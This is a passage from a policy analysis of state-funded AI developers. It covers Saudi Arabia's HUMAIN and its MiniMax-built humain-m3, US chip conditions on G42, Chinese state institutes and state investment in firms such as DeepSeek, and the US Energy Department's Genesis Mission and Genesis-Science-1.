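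Even strict investors would probably not look closely at HUMAIN's models, because most of the money is going into data centres. Its platform, HUMAIN Node, offers models from HUMAIN and other developers, and Middle East AI News (2026) describes a strategy of treating them as interchangeable layers running on the same computing and security systems. If customers disliked HUMAIN's ALLaM model, they could switch to another company's model on the same platform and keep paying HUMAIN for computing. A listed HUMAIN would face much more pressure to keep its data centres full than to make its own models safe.

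HUMAIN also plans a venture fund worth $10 billion or more. Amin told reporters that it will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres for part of their computing or to employ people in the kingdom. Some of HUMAIN's future revenue may therefore come from companies spending money that HUMAIN invested in them. Investors would have to subtract that revenue to judge whether customers preferred its services.

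### humain-m3, a model commissioned from China

On 3 September 2026, at the LEAP technology conference in Riyadh, HUMAIN (2026) announced humain-m3, an Arabic model that it had commissioned from MiniMax, a Shanghai company that listed its shares in Hong Kong in January. MiniMax had released the weights (parameters) of its M3 model in June, three months before the announcement. humain-m3 is a version of M3 that was trained further on more than one trillion tokens of text originally written in Arabic. It has 428 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for any one token.

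Commissioning a model may well be the quickest way for a rich state to get one close to the frontier. According to figures from the think tank CNAS, cited by Wallstreetcn, 67 countries had started 184 government-supported AI projects by mid-2026, and the number of national models built on open-weight models had more than doubled since the end of 2024. Wallstreetcn presents governments as a new source of growth for Chinese developers. MiniMax's shares rose as much as 11.3% on the morning after the announcement but closed only 1.8% higher.

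HUMAIN reported results on seven public Arabic benchmarks, and humain-m3 came first on five. Wallstreetcn gives these averages:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| humain-m3 | 89.37% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 87.34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 87.30% |
| MiniMax M3, before the Arabic training | 80.34% |

HUMAIN's model leads the American models by about two points, on tests that HUMAIN chose and whose results it reported itself. The nine-point gain over M3 is more impressive, because it compares the model with its starting point. Both figures measure how well the model understands and reasons in Arabic, not whether it refuses Arabic requests for help making a weapon.

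HUMAIN made the model available to developers, researchers and companies as a research preview on the day of the announcement, when by its own account the safety training was unfinished. It expected to release the weights after "completion of safety training and alignment, currently targeted for next month", according to the text GDN Online carried. Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests and follow its developer's rules. M3's original safety training may also have been weakened, since researchers have repeatedly found that further training can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it.

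This order of events is defensible because HUMAIN runs the preview on its own computers, so it can monitor how people use the model and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Weights can't be withdrawn once people have downloaded them. If a developer is going to show people an unfinished model, it is better to host a preview and hold back the weights until the safety work is done than to release both at once.

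The weights do not seem to have been released in October. LLM Reference's *HUMAIN M3*, a catalogue entry from early September, listed them as not released, and by early December there was still no report of a release or any public safety evaluation of the model. TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026) reports a release on 23 October, but of MiniMax's own model, not the Arabic one.

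The delay could mean that HUMAIN found problems and took the time to fix them, as people hope a developer free of revenue pressure will do. It could also mean that the project's purpose was the announcement itself. HUMAIN could settle the question by publishing what it tested and what it found. Instead, according to *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027* (Alhamawi, 2026), it promised in November that the world's largest open-weight model, with 3 trillion parameters, would be available in Saudi Arabia in December.

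The delay by itself proves little because commercial labs also miss their dates, but the timing of the announcement is more telling. HUMAIN showed its model at a national technology conference before the safety training was complete, even though state developers were expected to have less reason to hurry. This is only one case, and a hosted preview is a mild form of hurrying, but it fits the suspicion that state developers can face pressure from ministers' schedules instead of from competitors.

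Splitting the work between two companies also makes it harder to say who is responsible for the model. HUMAIN commissioned it and MiniMax delivered it, so each can blame the other if it gives dangerous advice. MiniMax has a commercial interest in satisfying HUMAIN, which has so far publicised speed and Arabic scores. MiniMax is still subject to market discipline, but because its customer is a state developer, it is rewarded for whatever that developer cares about.

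The arrangement also leaves MiniMax with some power over a model meant to strengthen Saudi independence. HUMAIN plans to use the MiniMax Community License. The version that covers M3, as summarised in SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3*, requires commercial users to display "Built with MiniMax M3" and companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue to get MiniMax's written permission. Unless HUMAIN negotiated different terms, a large Saudi bank would need permission from MiniMax, a Shanghai company, before using the Saudi model.

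### What foreign suppliers demand

Microsoft imposed the first major foreign conditions on a Gulf developer when it invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. G42 removed equipment made by China's Huawei and moved work to Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft gained a board seat and the right to audit how G42 used its technology. The two companies also made a binding assurance agreement backed by the American and Emirati governments.

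When Microsoft and G42 announced the deal, they said it covered responsible AI as well as trade and security law. They did not describe any test that a model must pass or any result that would stop a release. G42 met the concrete demand to remove Huawei's equipment, but outsiders cannot tell whether the responsible AI part of the agreement has ever changed what the company does.

The US government's conditions became stricter as G42 asked for more chips. In November 2025 it cleared G42 to buy 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300-class systems and HUMAIN to buy a similar number, on condition that both companies met security and reporting requirements. By February 2026 G42 was building a monitoring system to American specifications. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, called the system "unprecedented" and told Congress that it would let American officials confirm that nobody was using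 G42's computing clusters in breach of US export rules.

A US rule then relaxed the licensing on 10 July 2026. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), UAE government agencies can buy advanced chips without a licence, as can G42 and its subsidiary Core42 until 6 April 2027. To keep this permission, the two companies must become American companies by then or apply again. Other Emirati companies can also apply, and US officials will judge them case by case on national security, foreign policy and their record of complying with export rules.

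The rule's approval of government agencies does not extend to state-owned corporations, or to the agencies' contractors and grantees. This could matter a great deal to TII and MBZUAI, because an institute that counts as part of the government gets chips under an approval with no expiry date, while one that counts as a grantee has to apply like a company. The kind of developer most insulated from commercial competition may therefore face the fewest foreign conditions.

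All these conditions concern who owns the chips, where they are and who can use them. The main worry is that Chinese companies or armed forces could gain access through the Gulf. US rules also restrict some dangerous uses of the chips, such as work on weapons. The July rule does not cover how ordinary AI models behave. G42 could lose its chip supply by renting computers to a prohibited Chinese customer, even if all its models were safe, but releasing a chatbot that gave people false medical advice would not put that supply at risk.

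Supplier pressure clearly works, though. G42 gave up Huawei, accepted an American company on its board and let the US government monitor its data centres. Bloomberg, as cited by TNW, reports that G42 executives have held early talks about selling a majority of the company to American firms. Users of Jais or K2 Think could not have obtained any of this. G42's concessions show that a rich state developer will change its behaviour for an outsider who controls something it cannot replace. If the United States made chip sales depend on safety tests, G42 would very likely run the tests.

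Chip policy also serves many other purposes. The July rule praises the UAE's help against Iran and notes Emirati investment in the United States of more than $1 trillion. *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report by Senate Banking Democrats, alleges that Emirati officials and companies put half a billion dollars into the Trump family's cryptocurrency business four days before the president's inauguration, and that the administration then took at least ten policy actions that benefited the UAE. Helberg rejected the suggestion of a link and told Congress that the United States wants to export chips anyway. Whoever is right, a supplier that trades chips for military help and investment may not want to use its bargaining power on safety tests.

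Strict suppliers also give their customers a reason to look elsewhere. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 a few days after its launch because of a US export-control order, and restored it worldwide in July, less than three weeks later. Wallstreetcn argues that the episode reminded governments that another country can cut off a model they reach over the internet. A government can avoid that risk by running an open-weight model on local computers.

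HUMAIN seems to want both kinds of supplier. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) describes Saudi Arabia deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing large American partnerships. The country does not yet have the UAE's favourable export status, and Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Hancock that HUMAIN is bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for an arrangement like G42's. Washington could then ask HUMAIN for the same concessions over its data centres, but it would have much less influence over a model that HUMAIN had ordered from Shanghai and already held on its own computers.

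## China's state research institutes and partly state-owned AI companies

The Chinese state funds two different groups of AI developers. City and national governments created research institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and pay for most of their work. State investors also buy shares in AI companies such as DeepSeek and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), usually without taking control. The institutes depend much less on customers than the companies do, and the companies make nearly all of China's leading models. Foreign accounts often overlook these differences and treat the two groups as a single national effort.

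### Three institutes and their funders

*Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC* (He, 2020) reports that Shanghai's acting mayor unveiled the Shanghai AI Laboratory at the World AI Conference in July 2020. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes, describes how this laboratory and two others get their money.

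| Institute | Main funders | Leadership | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai's government, possibly also the national government | Zhou Bowen, director since July 2024 | InternLM (text), InternVL (text and images), Intern-S1 (science) |
| Beijing Academy of AI | Beijing's government and the Ministry of Science and Technology | Huang Tiejun, dean for several years | Wu Dao 2.0 (2021) |
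| Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shenzhen | The governments of Shenzhen and Guangdong province, possibly also the national government | Gao Wen, director | Supplied computing power for PanGu-α and ERNIE 3.0 Titan (2021) |

None of the three appears to publish a full budget or its rules for choosing a director, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much control the funders have. The Shanghai laboratory's first two directors both had business experience. Tang Xiao'ou, who died in late 2023, founded the computer-vision company SenseTime. Zhou, the next director, had worked at IBM and the online retailer JD.com.

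Peng Cheng Laboratory mainly provides computing power to other researchers. It also runs simulated networks for practising cyberattacks and defence, and it works formally with the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology. A military user may be as demanding as a paying customer, but it will not complain publicly.

### How Shanghai assigns and judges the work

The *Profile* by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, classes the Shanghai AI Laboratory as one of the country's "New R&D Institutes". The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission, a city department, has registered 36 of these institutes. It says it sets each institute's tasks to fit the institute's purpose and allocates money according to those tasks. Funding is stable for three to five years, and the commission lists what the money may not pay for instead of approving each purchase. A manager tracks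 each institute's progress towards milestones for research, turning results into products and supporting industry.

The commission does not name the AI laboratory in its description, so it is only an inference that the laboratory works under these rules. If it does, its funding combines two of the arrangements in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Stable funding over several years resembles the fixed payment, which leaves room for work that is hard to measure. The milestones draw effort away from such work, because products and industrial partners are easy to count and safety is not among the three categories.

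The milestones also mean an institute without paying customers can still have commercial goals. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab launches summer recruitment for global research talent* (2025) advertised for "innovation chain" specialists, whose duties included commercialising technology.

The laboratory also helps to direct research elsewhere in the city. In April 2025 it and the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission issued a call for proposals, *关于发布2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知* (2025). Its topics included robots that teach themselves new skills and models that keep adapting as their surroundings change. The call set a goal for each topic and offered up to two grants of 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for one year's work, which is far too little to train a large model. The city funds its own institutes for much longer, so the outside teams have less room for the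 slow projects that long-term funding is supposed to allow.

### From a city priority to a released model

Intern-S1, which the laboratory released in July 2025, is a good example of what this system produces. It is a model for scientific work, and science was already a priority, since another topic in the April call was improving how models reason about scientific tasks. (Those grants began only on 1 July, too late to contribute much to Intern-S1.)

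The laboratory built the model on Qwen3, an open-weight language model from the private company Alibaba. It joined Qwen3 to its own image-reading component and trained the combination on 5 trillion more tokens, about half of them scientific. It released the weights of the 241-billion-parameter model on 26 July, the opening day of that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. Versions of InternLM had come out at the same event in 2023 and 2024.

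DeepSeek chooses its projects more simply, because one person decides. Its founder, the hedge-fund billionaire Liang Wenfeng, controlled nearly the whole company and refused outside money for years, according to Fortune (2026). When he accepted some in 2026, he told investors that he puts basic research and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities, ahead of short-term profit, according to The Decoder (2026). Because Liang could pay its bills, DeepSeek depended little on its customers before the state owned any of it.

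Moonshot, the private company behind the Kimi models, has less protection. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) found in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that text models earn Chinese developers little at home, so growth depends increasingly on users abroad, who can also choose American models. Moonshot loses revenue at once if Kimi disappoints these users. The Shanghai laboratory may miss a milestone if scientists are dissatisfied with Intern-S1, but it probably keeps its funding until the current term ends.

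Intern-S1's release date alone doesn't show whether officials pressed for the timing or the developer simply wanted publicity. The date seems to support the prediction that state developers work to political calendars, but Moonshot and Zhipu also announced Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 just before the 2026 conference, so companies like to have something new to show there too.

### How much of the companies the state owns

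*Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025), a working paper from the European Corporate Governance Institute, examines 15 companies that the Chinese government named as AI "national champions" between 2017 and 2019. It draws on company constitutions, annual reports, regulations and procurement contracts, as well as case studies and a few interviews. It analyzes the state's roles as investor, regulator and customer separately. Cheng and Lim acknowledge that public documents cannot reveal every channel of influence.

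Their first finding is that the state usually owns a minority of the shares or none. The average state holding was 6.17% in December 2024, but few of the companies were close to that average:

| Company | State holding |
|---|---|
| Hikvision (surveillance cameras) | 41.6% |
| Yitu (facial recognition) | 23.72% |
| Ping An (finance) | 13.43% |
| iFlytek (speech technology) | 13.25% |
| Qihoo 360 (internet security) | 0.56% |
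| The other ten, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent | 0% |

Without Hikvision, the average falls to 3.6%. In their text, Cheng and Lim count three companies with any state equity, but their table shows five. By either count, most of the companies have none.

A small state shareholding can bring a lot of influence. The state-owned phone company China Mobile holds about 12% of iFlytek and nominates a director to the committee that advises on its long-term strategy. Some state bodies hold "golden shares", often only 1% of a company, which let them veto major decisions such as the choice of executives. A fund controlled by China's internet regulator has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba. Where the state owns no shares, a founder often has a seat in a national political body, which can give the state influence over the company and the company influence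 over policy. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, used his seat to lobby for rules that favour self-driving cars.

A golden share lets an official block a company's decisions, but it does not pay for a failed model, and an investor with a 1% stake loses little if the company closes. The Chinese state can therefore strongly influence a company that still depends on revenue from customers. DeepSeek was in almost the opposite position in its early years, with no state shareholder and little need to please customers.

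### State money in Zhipu and DeepSeek

The list of national champions predates ChatGPT and leaves out Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot. State investors have since become much more active. According to PitchBook data cited by Fortune, government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025.

Chinese cities compete to invest in AI companies such as Zhipu. In March 2025 alone, state investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put at least 1.8 billion yuan (about $250 million) into the company. Zhipu later listed in Hong Kong, and by June 2026 its market value was $95 billion, according to the South China Morning Post. A company of that size can raise far more from other investors than those cities provided, so Zhipu now depends less on city funding to survive.

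DeepSeek moved in the other direction. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* gives details of its October 2026 funding, and Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) summarises that article.

| | First outside round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | About 50 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| State investors' share of the money | 2% | About 27% |
| From the national AI fund | 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |
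| From Tencent | 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |

The state supplied about 19% of the money over both rounds, but its share of the company is much smaller because investors bought only part of DeepSeek. In the first round, the national AI fund paid 1 billion yuan for roughly 0.3% of a company worth about $50 billion. It was the only outside investor to keep its voting rights. The other outside investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, give up their votes and hold their shares for five years unless DeepSeek listed sooner. The fund's 0.3% vote cannot overrule Liang, but it gives the fund a formal say that Tencent, which invested ten times as much, did not get.

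Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that China Mobile and China Telecom, both state-owned, also invested in the second round through a partnership. They may therefore have no direct vote either.

Eastmoney, citing The Information's sources, reports that DeepSeek doubled the size of the second round partway through because of rising prices for advanced Nvidia chips and worries about an AI bubble. State investors supplied much of the extra money. Graylin and colleagues describe DeepSeek as having no conventional business model and a valuation that rests partly on the belief that the state will support it in the long run. Such a belief makes a budget constraint soft, and the jump from 2% to 27% will have strengthened it. The jump is still weaker evidence of a soft constraint than a rescue would be, because DeepSeek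 was not failing and private investors supplied most of the money.

Some companies turn state investors away. Graylin and colleagues report that central and local governments both want shares in start-ups, but founders who hope to sell abroad often resist because foreign customers and regulators distrust state ownership. Commercial pressure therefore discourages these founders from taking state money that would insulate them from competition.

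### Local governments that subsidise and look away

Cheng and Lim also find that local governments steer companies mainly with money. Shenzhen, for example, offers up to 500 million yuan a year for the research and training of AI models. Officials have personal reasons to be generous because, according to Graylin and colleagues, their superiors judge them on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. An official's record on social stability could suffer if a model causes a public scandal, but probably not if it gives bad advice that attracts little attention.

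The same officials can also relax rules to attract a company. In 2022 Wuhan became one of the first Chinese cities to let Baidu run driverless taxis on public roads, although no national law covered who was liable for a crash. Baidu had more than 400 of them there by 2024, when one hit a pedestrian, drawing new attention to their safety and insurance.

The state owns none of Baidu, according to Cheng and Lim's table, but Baidu still gained some protection from the outside pressure that keeps companies careful. In the American self-driving industry, the threat of losing a licence caused much of the caution that people credit to the market. A city competing for a company's investment will find that threat harder to make, so local support can weaken oversight of a private company even when the state owns no shares in it.

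### Government contracts and data

Earlier studies found that Chinese companies with police contracts went on to develop more new products, and explained this partly by their access to surveillance data. Cheng and Lim's third finding is that the contracts they read strictly limited what companies could do with the data. A railway police department required Yitu to hand over the source code and documents for a facial recognition system, keep no copies, and return and delete the data it had used. Sichuan's provincial government could charge Huawei 30% of the contract's value for failing to return or destroy its data.

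Cheng and Lim suggest that companies innovate after such contracts because the government pays them to adapt their products to its needs. This is plausible, but a contract only shows what a company promised. They examine just two contracts in detail and accept that informal data sharing could exist. Other parts of the state are more generous with data. One health company told Graylin and colleagues that it had free access to data covering roughly 300 million patients a year.

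The Chinese government can be a strict customer, at least on paper. The penalties it sets are for leaks and misuse of its own data, so they protect the government better than the people whose faces the system recognises.

### Is there a centrally directed race?

In late 2024 MERICS described state-backed laboratories as frontrunners in China's advanced AI development. Two years later, companies clearly led, with Zhipu's GLM, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, MiniMax's M-series and DeepSeek's models. None of the country's leading general-purpose models comes from the three institutes, one of which built its Intern-S1 from an Alibaba model.

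These companies compete hard on price. In May 2024, after DeepSeek released a very cheap model, Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97% and Baidu made two of its own free. Many developers have since dropped out. Graylin and colleagues report that exhibitors showed more than 100 models at the 2025 World AI Conference and far fewer a year later. A system in which many cities each back a local developer could easily produce a hundred overlapping models, whereas a central planner would have little reason to start with so many.

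Under the national champions programme, the government assigned self-driving cars to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba and medical imaging to Tencent. It did not assign general-purpose language models to any of the 15 companies in the programme. Alibaba became a leader in that field anyway, and DeepSeek and Moonshot did not exist when the government drew up the list of companies.

It is doubtful whether Chinese developers are racing toward AGI. Graylin and colleagues found that most of them define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term aim among several. Liang is unusually committed to AGI, but he is a private founder who mostly used his own money.

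The central government still has considerable power over the companies. It is helping to decide which chip designers get production capacity at SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, and the companies that train on Chinese chips depend on those decisions. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that the government was considering limits on foreign access to the most capable Chinese models. Laboratory leaders told Graylin and colleagues the same month that nobody had pressed them to stop releasing model weights, so either they did not yet know about the plan or officials had not agreed on it. Beijing seems to control some of what the companies need and could restrict where they sell, while the companies decide what to build. If scarce chips start going to the companies that follow official priorities, it will become more accurate to describe Chinese AI development as a race directed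 by the state.

### What the institutes do instead

The institutes do a lot of work that helps other developers. The Shanghai laboratory's OpenCompass, first published in 2023, is a free platform that runs hundreds of tests on Chinese and foreign models. The Beijing academy runs a similar platform called FlagEval, hosts one of China's main AI conferences and helps write technical standards. A company has little reason to pay for tools that help its rivals as much as itself. These projects are some of the best evidence from China that public money can support useful work that customers would not fund.

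Graylin and colleagues argue that the Shanghai laboratory tests models well because it also trains them, and so understands how they fail and how developers can make scores misleading. But training models also makes the laboratory a competitor of the companies it tests. There is little public evidence that it can demand to see a company's model before release, or that a bad test result would stop the release.

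The funder's priorities also affect what the tests cover. As of 2024, the safety category of FlagEval, the academy's main testing platform, checked whether a model would help with cyberattacks or reveal private information, and whether it "maliciously slanders the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. It did not test whether a model could escape human control, although Huang, the academy's dean, had co-written a paper in 2021 with Gao of Peng Cheng Laboratory warning of that danger. The gap existed even though the academy had no customers to divert its attention and its leader had worried about the problem for at least three years.

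The institutes' largest contribution to Chinese models may be the people who have worked there. Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua University, led the Beijing academy's Wu Dao project and co-founded Zhipu. Yang Zhilin, who later founded Moonshot, also worked on Wu Dao. Wu Dao 2.0 had 1.75 trillion parameters, enormous for 2021, but never became a widely used product. By that measure, it was the kind of project that a soft budget keeps alive for too long. But it gave Tang and Yang early experience with very large models, and their companies now make some of China's best models.

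## The US Department of Energy's national laboratories

The US Department of Energy (DOE) has 17 national laboratories, whose work ranges from nuclear weapons to soil microbes. Like the Shanghai institutes, they receive public money for tasks that officials approve and do not depend on sales. Their funding is less steady because Congress votes on it every year, often late, while Shanghai says it supports its institutes for three to five years at a time.

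### How a contractor runs a government laboratory

Sixteen of the laboratories are government-owned and contractor-operated. DOE owns the buildings and computers, and a contractor runs the site and employs the staff, so the scientists are not civil servants. The contractor may be a university, a non-profit or a partnership that includes companies. A company set up by the University of Chicago runs Argonne, the laboratory that has done the most work on large language models.

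DOE grades each contractor every year. Laboratories under its Office of Science, which funds most of its basic research, are graded on eight goals. The first three cover scientific results, research facilities and project management. The other five cover leadership, safety and the environment, business systems, buildings, and security. Grades on the first three determine how much of its fee the contractor earns, and grades on the other five can reduce that amount but not raise it. The fee is small. Argonne's is a few million dollars a year, while the laboratory's budget is more than $1 billion. Good grades can also lead DOE to extend the contract, which is worth much more than the fee.

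This sensibly addresses the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described, because a contractor cannot make up for a bad safety record with excellent science. But the safety grade covers injuries, radiation and pollution, and none of the eight goals specifically covers how an AI model behaves after its release.

A contractor that performs badly can lose its contract to run a laboratory. The University of California ran Los Alamos from 1943 until 2006, when DOE gave the contract to a new consortium after a series of security and management failures. That consortium lost the contract in 2018. Most of the staff stayed both times. DOE can therefore punish a laboratory's managers without closing it, but a change of contractor might have little effect on a team whose AI model had failed.

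The Department of Energy (DOE)'s *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief* puts the office's budget at $8.24 billion, which supports more than 22,000 researchers. Congress divides this money by field before DOE spends it, so DOE cannot freely move funds from particle physics to language models. However, each laboratory's director can spend a small share of the budget on projects the laboratory chooses.

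Congress can also cancel a project partway through, as it did in 1993 with the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas. By then DOE had spent about $2 billion, and the expected total cost had risen to around $11 billion. Congress had many other uses for the money, whereas a funder with money to spare would have been tempted to finish the project.

An AI project at the national laboratories has to satisfy a DOE programme manager and the reviewers who judge its next proposal. Its users are scientists, who usually pay nothing, though the team may find it harder to win its next grant if scientists don't use the model. Scientists are good at noticing wrong answers in their own fields, so their feedback could be better than most customers', but the team has less to lose by ignoring it than a company would.

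### From AuroraGPT to the Genesis Mission

Argonne's main attempt to build its own language model is AuroraGPT, named after its Aurora supercomputer, which has more than 60,000 Intel graphics chips. Intel announced the project in 2023 as a scientific model with up to a trillion parameters, but the version that Argonne's researchers have described in most detail has about 7 billion. Physicists, chemists and climate scientists also compete for time on Aurora, so the AuroraGPT team could not use it the way a commercial lab uses its own data centre.

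The work then became part of the much larger Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. This DOE-led effort aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. DOE is building a platform that connects its supercomputers, datasets and automated laboratories to AI agents, which are models that plan and carry out tasks. The agents are supposed to propose hypotheses, run simulations and operate experiments. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) names Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, as director.

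In December 2025 DOE announced $320 million in first awards. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, lists $30 million of this for the Transformational AI Model Consortium. Lockwood suspects that this is the Trillion Parameter Consortium, which Argonne helped start in 2023, renamed.

| Announced | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $320 million | First awards, including existing programmes |
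| July 2026 | More than $250 million | 278 research projects |
| July 2026 | More than $5 billion | Pledge covering about 15 federal agencies |
| October 2026 | $159 million | 12 larger projects |
| By November 2026 | $2.5 billion | Companies' contributions, including computing and access to models |

The amounts may overlap, and the White House did not specify where the $5 billion would come from or when agencies would spend it.

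Most Genesis Mission projects use AI for science and do not build general-purpose models. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 87 projects led by national laboratories, 168 by universities, 19 by companies and four by non-profits. By October DOE counted 297 projects in the first year, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence" in that title covers tasks such as designing microchips and running particle accelerators.

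DOE's funding method for these projects should help it avoid the soft budget problem. According to *美“创世纪计划”首批AI研究资助名单公布* (王, 2026), which summarises a report in the journal Science, all but one of the 278 projects chosen in July received $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months. Teams that do well can then compete for $6 million to $15 million. Giving even the minimum to all 277 projects would cost about $1.7 billion, which DOE does not have, so its threat to stop weak projects is believable. The director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory expected only about one in ten to go further.

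However, nine months is a short time for slow research. Genesis has gained some protection against weak projects by giving up much of the long-term support that is supposed to be the main advantage of public funding.

### The dispute over diverted research money

Many physicists expect their own fields to pay for Genesis. DOE received more than 5,000 proposals in the first round and funded less than 5.6% of them. Jaki Noronha-Hostler of the University of Illinois asked whether the money was existing machine-learning funding sent through a new channel or would come from theorists and people who build experiments.

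IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* explains that most of the early funding came from DOE's regular budget, including work the Office of Science already supported, and from the laboratories' discretionary research funds. Lockwood describes DOE as having "recolored" the first $320 million. That sum included $79 million for SciDAC, a scientific computing programme that began in 2001, and $16 million for DIII-D, a fusion experiment in California. Relabelling a fusion experiment does not take money from anyone, but it makes Genesis's new funding look larger than it is.

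The administration's plans for 2027 gave physicists a better reason to worry. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* proposes cutting particle physics research by $151 million and nuclear physics research and operations by $120 million, or about 17% each. According to the American Institute of Physics, the Office of Science's computing programme would lose only 1%. The administration also requested $1.2 billion for DOE's new Office of AI and Quantum. Cho quotes a longtime observer of the department who warned, "We can't abandon the rest of science."

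*Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil pushed back on claims that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. He told Axios in *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that the mission would last only if Congress increased science funding and passed a bipartisan law to establish it.

The budgets Congress has passed give some support to Gil's position. Particle physics received $1.225 billion in 2025 and $1.235 billion in 2026, so the field as a whole had not lost money to Genesis. But DOE can favour AI projects within a field without changing its total, so individual physicists can still lose grants. The 2027 request is harder to reconcile with Gil's position, since it would cut funding for physics and increase it for AI.

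Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion request, and that a Senate draft offered about $468 million for Genesis across three offices. In late November the laboratories were still running at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. "We are limited by funding," Gil told Wilkinson.

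This political limit is firmer than any that HUMAIN or TII seems to face at home. Lawmakers weigh Genesis against other research, jobs in their districts and the rest of the federal budget, and they may never discuss whether a model invents data. Gil has been giving members of Congress demonstrations to win their support, so a laboratory that wants money next year has reason to produce something that looks impressive in a short meeting.

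### Who is building Genesis-Science-1

The laboratories do little of the work on DOE's most ambitious language model, Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model for scientific research. DOE and the San Francisco company Arcee AI announced it on 22 July 2026, the day of DOE's Genesis Mission summit. Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) describes the division of labour.

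| Part of the work | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Computing power | Arcee |
| Scientific data and software | Laboratories and outside contributors |
| Selecting and preparing training data | Arcee |
| Training | Arcee |
| Designing evaluations | Laboratory scientists |
| Carrying out evaluations | Arcee |
| Checking the scientific results | Laboratory scientists |
| Release | Arcee |

Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes a "trillion-parameter-class" model built on the company's next generation of Trinity models. The largest existing Trinity model, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters. Arcee promised to release the weights, a technical report and public demonstrations by the end of 2026, so that laboratories could keep a fixed version on their own computers. The model was still under development in August, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department wants to create science-specific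 AI models*, and Arcee does not seem to have released it by early December.

The design includes some safeguards. Genesis-Science-1 will train in copies of real research projects, with old code, conflicting records and simulations that stopped halfway. When scientists use it, it will work in a sandbox, an isolated system where mistakes cannot spread, and the surrounding software will record every tool it uses and every change it makes. People will approve decisions about safety, security, publication and computing resources. However, these controls are part of the system around the model, so someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

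DOE reviews the laboratories' materials before they enter the project, which should keep secrets out of the training data. A separate five-stage process for contributors covers scientific value, legal rights, readiness for evaluation, technical fit and final selection. Neither partner has described a similar process for deciding whether the finished model is too dangerous to release. Checking documents one by one is not enough, because a model can combine information from harmless documents into dangerous advice.

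The schedule is also tighter than it would need to be for a project with no customers. The first deadline for proposing training data was 6 August, the day before DOE announced the initiative on its own website, but the Department of Energy (2026) gave contributors until 14 August instead. Those offering material for the later stages of training had to deliver it by 14 September, which left Arcee about three and a half months to meet its own deadline.

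The hurry may come partly from Arcee, which has private investors to impress. *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company announced new funding eight weeks after the summit. All of Arcee's 2025 models together had cost about $20 million, including salaries. The $30 million consortium award would have covered that, and DOE owns some of the fastest computers in the world, so funding and computers do not fully explain why DOE went to Arcee. A team that has recently trained several large models from start to finish is probably harder for a laboratory to get, especially when commercial labs can pay more.

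### Developers, adapters or evaluators?

The laboratories mainly adapt models that companies have built, train specialised models for science, and evaluate both. They are not frontier developers of general-purpose AI. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team* says the mission's agents are "built atop the best frontier reasoning models from U.S. industry". It also describes plans for versions of frontier models tuned for the department's needs.

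Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that Reflection AI, an American open-weight developer, will also provide models to the laboratories. Meta says its models power some of the first Genesis projects, including work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

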